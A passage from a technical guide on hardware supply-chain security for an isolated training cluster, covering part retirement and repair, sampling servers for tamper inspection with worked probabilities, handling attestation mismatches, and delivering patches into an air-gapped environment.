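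1. Record its serial number, firmware versions and logs.
2. Remove its certificate from the cluster's accepted list.
3. Keep the drives, and destroy them if they have failed.
4. Erase the DPU's storage and reset the BMC's settings, if the part has either.
5. Change any password or key stored on the part that other machines also use.

If the operator can't erase the part and it held anything sensitive, destroying it is safer than returning it under warranty. Retiring a whole server takes the same steps, plus clearing the TPM. The operator should delete the server's inventory record last, since the record shows which parts still need erasing.

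A part returning from repair should go through every step of the working order, even if it has the same serial number. The operator should install it in a test server first, in case it attacks the BMC or the host, and clean that server before using it again. The repair shop should list every component it replaced, much as NSA asks resellers to.

NVIDIA's repair process is similar. Its software cleans and quarantines the machine before the repair (*Release Instance for Full Repair*) and keeps it in quarantine if the repair fails (*Repair Tenant Workflow*).

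Replacement parts need particular care because they can inherit the old part's role. In Cisco's *Preparing a failed switch for RMA and installing the replacement*, the new switch takes over the failed one's role in the network. This saves configuration work, but an operator who hasn't checked the new switch gives an unknown device a trusted position.

### How many servers to open

Automated checks can cover every server, and NSA suggests testing a random subset only until the process is fully automated. Opening servers to read flash or inspect boards takes much longer, so most operators will open just a sample.

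Suppose that 10 servers in a batch of 1,000 contain altered parts and the operator opens 100 at random. The first altered server has a 900 in 1,000 chance of staying closed. If it does, the second has an 899 in 999 chance, and so on down to 891 in 991 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.35, so the operator has a 65% chance of opening at least one altered server. In general, for a batch of N servers with K altered, opening n of them gives:

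chance of opening at least one = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The calculation assumes that the check always detects an altered server. If it misses half, each altered server has a 5% chance of discovery instead of 10%, and the overall chance falls to 40%.

The last column is based on one person working 40 hours a week and the earlier estimate of 235 hours to read the BMC and host boot chips in 100 servers.

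| Altered servers in 1,000 | Quality of the check | Chance of finding one by opening 100 | Servers to open for 95% | Working time for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finds every alteration | 65% | 258 | 15 weeks |
| 10 | Misses half | 40% | 517 | 30 weeks |
| 1 | Finds every alteration | 10% | 950 | 56 weeks |
| 1 | Misses half | 5% | Impossible in one pass | – |

If one server in a batch of 1,000 has been altered and the check misses half of alterations, opening and checking every server gives only a 50% chance of finding it. Five independent passes would raise this to 97%, but repeating the same check may not help. For example, a flash comparison that leaves out the BMC's settings will miss a malicious settings file every time. A different method, such as a board inspection or a signed measurement, is more useful than repeating the flash comparison.

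Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against tampering with much of a batch, but a poor one against interception of a single server. A clean sample of 100 does not rule out tampering, since a batch with 28 altered servers would still pass about 5% of the time.

After delivery, the operator should randomly pick which servers to open, so that nobody in the supply chain can predict the sample. It should also open any server with damaged seals, an unexplained delay or a change of carrier.

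### When a result does not match

1. **Preserve.** Stop admitting servers from that batch. Save the signed reports and copy the flash before anyone updates or resets the server.
2. **Reread.** Repeat the check with another reader or verifier, and confirm the reference image. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* notes that firmware and driver updates change attestation evidence, so a clean server can fail against old reference values.
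3. **Widen the sample.** If the difference remains and the manufacturer can't explain it, check the same component in every server from the shipment, including those already in the cluster. One altered server in a sample of 100 suggests about ten in 1,000, but the true number could be one or several dozen.
4. **Replace.** If the problem affects only one server, replace the part and recheck everything that it could have written to. The whole server should go back to step 1 of the working order.
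5. **Reject the batch.** Do this if several servers have the same unexplained change, or if the manufacturer won't provide a reference for a component that the operator has reason to suspect.

NSA advises treating devices that fail acceptance as defective and returning them. This works for a missing TPM or a wrong part, but returning a server with a suspected implant sends the evidence back through the supply chain that may have introduced the implant. The purchase contract should let the operator keep such a server for examination and still get a refund or replacement.

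### Patching a closed cluster

Every update that enters an isolated cluster could also let an attacker bring something in, but refusing updates leaves known flaws open to anyone already inside. How urgent a patch is depends mainly on whether someone inside the cluster could reach the flaw it fixes.

Changing settings can often close the attack route without a delivery. Turning off network boot, IPMI or virtual functions closes it for several of the 2026 flaws described earlier, and the patches can then arrive with the next regular delivery. An emergency delivery makes sense when a user or compromised server inside the cluster could exploit the flaw and no setting prevents it.

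Each delivery can follow the same steps:

1. Download the package from the manufacturer on a connected machine. Check its signature, and compare its hash with a value obtained separately. IBM (2026) gave similar advice in an August bulletin about one of its BMCs, telling customers to use trusted sources and check the image before installing it.
2. Download the matching reference values, revocation data and DBX at the same time.
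3. Copy everything to a new drive, carry it in, and check the signatures again on a machine that has no connection to the training servers.
4. Update one quarantined server, remove its power and compare its fresh measurements with the new reference values. Then run ordinary training work on it.
5. Add the new values to the cluster's verifier and update the other servers in groups.
6. Remove the old values once every group has finished, so that a server with downgraded firmware fails attestation.
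7. Keep the drive inside the cluster or destroy it.

Operators need regular deliveries of reference data even when there is nothing to patch. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, written for confidential computing, allows a local copy of the data but requires the check to fail once the data expires. An operator who follows this rule and misses a delivery may be unable to admit repaired or replacement servers.

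Waiting a week or two before installing an update gives other customers time to notice a bad release that carries a genuine signature. The delay is sensible if a setting already blocks the flaw the update fixes. The operator should also keep the previous package in case the update has to be reversed. Some parts can't return to earlier firmware, such as the DGX H100's retimers after the July 2026 bundle, so the test on a single server is the last chance to catch a problem with them.
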